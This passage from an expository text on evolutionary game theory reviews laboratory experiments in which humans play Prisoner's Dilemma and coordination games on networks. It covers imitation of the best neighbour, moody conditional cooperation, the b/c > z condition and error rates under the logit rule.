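In the German experiment, about 75 per cent of choices matched what the highest earner in the neighbourhood had just done. Most of this match follows from the payoffs, so it is weak evidence of imitation. A cooperator earned 30 cents for each cooperating neighbour, and a defector earned the same plus a fixed 40 cents. A cooperator therefore needed at least two more cooperating neighbours than a defector to earn more. This was rare, so players who defected for any reason usually appeared to be copying the highest earner.

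Suppose that players never look at their neighbours and defect 80 per cent of the time, and that a defector is the highest earner in 90 per cent of neighbourhoods. The players' choices would match the highest earner's with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues tested how much of the match was coincidence by moving the players to random positions 10,000 times while keeping each player's sequence of choices. Any match that remains after this shuffling must be coincidence. The match with players in their real positions was only slightly higher than in the shuffled versions, although the difference was statistically significant.

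The Madrid experiment gave even weaker evidence that people imitate their most successful neighbour. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed 169 volunteers on a 13-by-13 lattice with eight neighbours each, to resemble Nowak and May's simulations. More than 70 per cent of choices matched the highest earner's, but this was not significantly more than in shuffled data. In questionnaires afterwards, nobody claimed to have copied the most successful neighbour. When the researchers simulated imitate-the-best with the same lattice and payoffs, cooperation either vanished or became almost universal, depending on the starting arrangement, but neither happened in the experiment.

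### Moody conditional cooperation

The Madrid volunteers played a weak Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player earned 7 cents for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator and nothing otherwise. They played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with neighbours who changed every round, and 58 with a new set of fixed neighbours. Cooperation began above 50 per cent and levelled off after about 25 rounds. It stayed near 20 per cent while neighbours were changing, rose to 32 per cent when neighbours became fixed again, and then fell back.

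The researchers looked at how players' choices varied with the number of neighbours who had just cooperated. Players who had just cooperated themselves were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Players who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate when surrounded by cooperators, and sometimes slightly less likely. This pattern, which the researchers called moody conditional cooperation, involves no comparison of payoffs. A player's response depends on her own last choice, or "mood", as well as on what her neighbours did.

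Part of the apparent effect of mood could reflect differences between people. Someone who has just cooperated is more likely to be a cooperative person, so she is more likely to cooperate again even if her mood has no effect. This would explain why people who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate than people who had just defected, but not why the two groups responded differently to their neighbours.

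People differed in their strategies. In the first part of the Madrid experiment, the researchers classified 125 players as moody conditional cooperators, 41 as always or mostly defecting, and only three as always or mostly cooperating. By the last part, there were 91 moody conditional cooperators and 69 defectors. A simulation in which every player followed the same average rule gave roughly the right level of cooperation but far too little variation in earnings.

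The two experiments differ on whether the pattern depends on having the same neighbours. In Madrid, it largely disappeared when neighbours changed every round, which suggests that players were rewarding or punishing particular people. In Germany, players behaved similarly with fixed and changing neighbours. Experience may explain the difference, because the Madrid players had already spent 47 rounds on a fixed lattice when their neighbours began to change, while the German players with changing neighbours had never played with fixed ones.

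The logit rule also fails to explain the German data. In a donation game, it gives everyone the same chance of defecting, whatever their neighbours do. Defectors surrounded by defectors defected again 75 per cent of the time, which would require K ≈ 0.36 euros. With that value, cooperators surrounded by cooperators should also have defected 75 per cent of the time, but they did so only 28 per cent of the time.

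This comparison also shows that exploration is a misleading name for some of these switches. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns 1.20 euros and would earn 1.60 by defecting, so her switch is a best response, even though she had no defector to copy. A defector who starts cooperating among four defectors loses 40 cents in that round, but she might be trying to persuade her neighbours to cooperate later.

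### Hubs did not help

In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues reported a much larger experiment, run from Zaragoza with 1,229 students in schools across Aragón. They put 625 students on a 25-by-25 lattice with four neighbours each, and the other 604 on a network where some had two neighbours and others as many as 16. The payoffs had the same proportions as in Madrid.

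The cooperation rate was almost the same on both networks. It started at around 60 per cent, soon fell to 40 and then declined slowly to about 30. Players with many neighbours did not cooperate significantly more or less often than others, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate. The largest payoff difference a player could see in her neighbourhood did not predict her next choice.

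This agrees with a prediction in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012). Its simulations used the mix of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators found in earlier experiments, and produced the same level of cooperation in a well-mixed population and on very different networks.

The Zaragoza experiment has a serious weakness as a test of whether hubs help cooperation, because it showed players each neighbour's average payoff per link. In the models, hubs lose their advantage when players compare average payoffs. The experiment does show that people who see only average payoffs cooperate no more on a network with hubs than on one without, as we would expect from the models.

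### Do people respond to their neighbours' earnings?

Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014) combined the German, Madrid and Zaragoza lattice data in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* and concluded that neighbours' payoffs hardly matter. The Fermi curve fits the German data well but not the Madrid or Zaragoza data. They argue that even the good fit is a side effect of moody conditional cooperation.

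Suppose that, with the German payoffs, a cooperator's best-paid defecting neighbour earned a euro. If the cooperator had three cooperating neighbours, she earned 90 cents, 10 cents less than the defector. If she had only one, she earned 30 cents, 70 cents less. A moody conditional cooperator is more likely to defect in the second case, because fewer of her neighbours cooperated. She would therefore seem to respond to the larger payoff gap even if she never looked at anyone's earnings.

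The researchers tested this by sorting the German choices by the number of cooperating neighbours. This number and a player's own choice determine her payoff, so any remaining variation in the payoff gap comes from what her neighbour earned. Within each group of choices, the chance of switching no longer depended noticeably on the gap. Simulated moody conditional cooperators also produced a curve like the Fermi rule's, but simulated players following the Fermi rule did not produce the moody pattern.

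Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested this directly by hiding the neighbours' earnings from some players. In Brussels, 144 people played 50 rounds on four-by-four lattices with R = 5, S = 0, T = 6 and P = 1. Eighty of them saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and 64 saw only the choices.

| Payoff of the neighbour minus the player's own | Chance of switching, earnings visible | Chance of switching, earnings hidden |
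|---|---|---|
| −10 points | 18% | 24% |
| 0 | 29% | 29% |
| +10 points | 44% | 35% |

These percentages come from the curves that Grujić and Lenaerts fitted to the choices. Players responded more strongly to a payoff gap when they could see it, so people take some account of their neighbours' earnings. But switching also rose with the gap when players couldn't see it, about two fifths as strongly, which supports the argument that the number of cooperating neighbours produces part of the pattern.

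Grujić and Lenaerts suggest that seeing a large gap in earnings might provoke a stronger emotional reaction rather than deliberate imitation. Cooperation fell slightly when earnings were visible, probably because the highest earners were usually defectors.

The Brussels data are about as noisy as the German data. The slope of the curve with visible earnings corresponds to K ≈ 15.5 points, or 3.9 times the gain from mutual cooperation, compared with 4.2 times in Germany. The two curves are not fully comparable, because the German one assumes that players with equal payoffs switch half of the time. Since part of each slope is unrelated to seeing earnings, the true response to a neighbour's success is probably weaker than either figure implies.

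### When fixed networks did help

In most of these experiments, the benefit of cooperation was small compared with its cost. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) argued in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* that a fixed network should help cooperation only if the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c exceeds the number of neighbours, z. Ohtsuki and colleagues derived this condition for death-birth updating under weak selection.

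Rand and colleagues arranged players in rings. In each round, a cooperator paid a cost c of 10 points per neighbour to give each neighbour b points. In the first experiment, 109 people at Yale played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. Cooperation stayed high when players kept the same neighbours but declined when the computer reshuffled them every round.

In the second experiment, 1,163 people played 15 rounds online. The researchers tried every combination of two, four or six neighbours with a ratio of 2, 4 or 6. When the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game, and cooperators formed clusters. Cooperation kept falling in the other combinations, and also when the researchers reshuffled the players, even if the ratio was high enough.

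We can compare other experiments using a generalised ratio, (R + T − P − S)/(T + P − R − S), which equals b/c in the donation game.

| Experiment | Neighbours | Ratio | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 3 | Fell from 70% to about 15% |
| Madrid | 8 | 5.7 | Fell from over 50% to about 20% |
| Zaragoza, lattice | 4 | 5.7 | Fell from about 60% to 30% |
| Brussels | 4 | 5 | Fell from 50% to between 30% and 40% |
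| Yale | 2 | 6 | Remained high |
| Online, ratio above number of neighbours | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 | Levelled off |
| Online, other combinations | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | Kept falling |

The condition also explains why Suri and Watts (2011) found that network structure had no significant effect on contributions. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, groups of 24 people played a public goods game on five different networks. Each player had five neighbours, but the ratio was only about 2.7.

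The Zaragoza and Brussels results are harder to explain, because the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours in both experiments. Rand and colleagues object that the Zaragoza experiment had only one group on each network, and that its school-age players may have experimented more than adults. Grujić and Lenaerts, who had expected between 45 and 60 per cent cooperation in Brussels, suggest that the condition may need revision.

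Exploration may account for some of the disagreement. In the online experiment, cooperators with only cooperating neighbours switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time when the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, and 14.1 per cent of the time when it didn't. If players switch spontaneously 5.1 per cent of the time, the theory requires a ratio above 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four. The ratio of 5 in Brussels barely meets this requirement, and would have fallen short if the switching rate had been slightly higher. The difference between 5.1 and 14.1 per cent also suggests that people explore less when cooperation is going well, whereas most models assume that exploration is a fixed property of the player.

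Even where the condition correctly predicts cooperation, it doesn't show that people follow death-birth updating. A cooperator pays zc in total, so b/c exceeds z exactly when the benefit from one cooperating neighbour exceeds her total cost. Rand and colleagues point out that people who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would therefore produce the same threshold. Reciprocity could also explain the result, since it is easier to sustain with few neighbours and large benefits. Rand and colleagues reply that cooperation declined in other experiments with fixed neighbours, where players could also reciprocate. But most of those experiments had more neighbours or lower benefit-to-cost ratios.

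*Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* describes simulated players who learn from their own results instead of copying successful neighbours. When each player has two neighbours, they cooperate more on a fixed network than on a reshuffled one if the benefit-to-cost ratio is 6, but not if it is 2. The simulations therefore match the experiments even though the players don't imitate each other.

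People can sustain cooperation at lower ratios if they can choose their partners. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when players could change their links frequently, because they dropped defectors and sought out cooperators. Cooperation failed when the links rarely changed.

### Are costly errors rarer?

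Coordination games are better suited to measuring errors, because a player has less strategic reason to choose the worse option. Long-run predictions for these games can also depend on whether all errors are equally likely or whether errors that reduce a player's payoff more are rarer, as the logit rule implies.

Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, analysed a laboratory experiment in which people tried to coordinate on a network. They found that 96 per cent of decisions were best responses to what the neighbours were currently doing. Deviations, which made up the other 4 per cent, were less frequent when they reduced the player's payoff more. This contradicts the assumption that all errors are equally likely and matches the prediction of the logit rule.

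Mäs and Nax also report that the error rate varied with players' recent payoffs as well as with the cost of an error, in a way that resembles trial and error, and that some people made more errors than others. They found little sign that errors clustered in time or in particular parts of the network.

Mäs and Nax found that errors vary with both the payoff lost by making them and past payoffs. The link with past payoffs matters because, as Bergin and Lipman objected, the long-run prediction can reverse if satisfied players experiment much less. Mäs and Nax's results therefore support the logit rule as an approximation but don't settle which equilibrium a population would favour.

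An error rate of 4 per cent also makes the long run shorter. If 12 stag hunters made mistakes at this rate, regardless of how much payoff they lost by them, they would take about 5,700 revisions on average to move to all-Hare, compared with about a million at 1 per cent. But 5,700 revisions is still nearly 500 per player, many more than in any of the experiments above.

A more recent experiment suggests that the amount of noise depends on which other games people are playing. In Frydman and Nunnari's *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* (2025), people played coordination games whose payoffs varied from game to game, and they coordinated more often when the payoffs came from a narrower range. Frydman and Nunnari explain this by proposing that people use limited cognitive resources efficiently, so they can tell payoffs apart more precisely when the payoffs vary less. They attribute nearly half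 of the variability in behaviour to this cognitive noise.

This result supports interpreting K at least partly as a limit on players' ability to process information, since stable hidden tastes would not change with the range of payoffs. It also creates a problem for estimating K in one experiment and using it in another. The logit rule with a fixed K gives the same choice probabilities for a game whatever other games the players have seen, but in this experiment people's choices depended on those other games.
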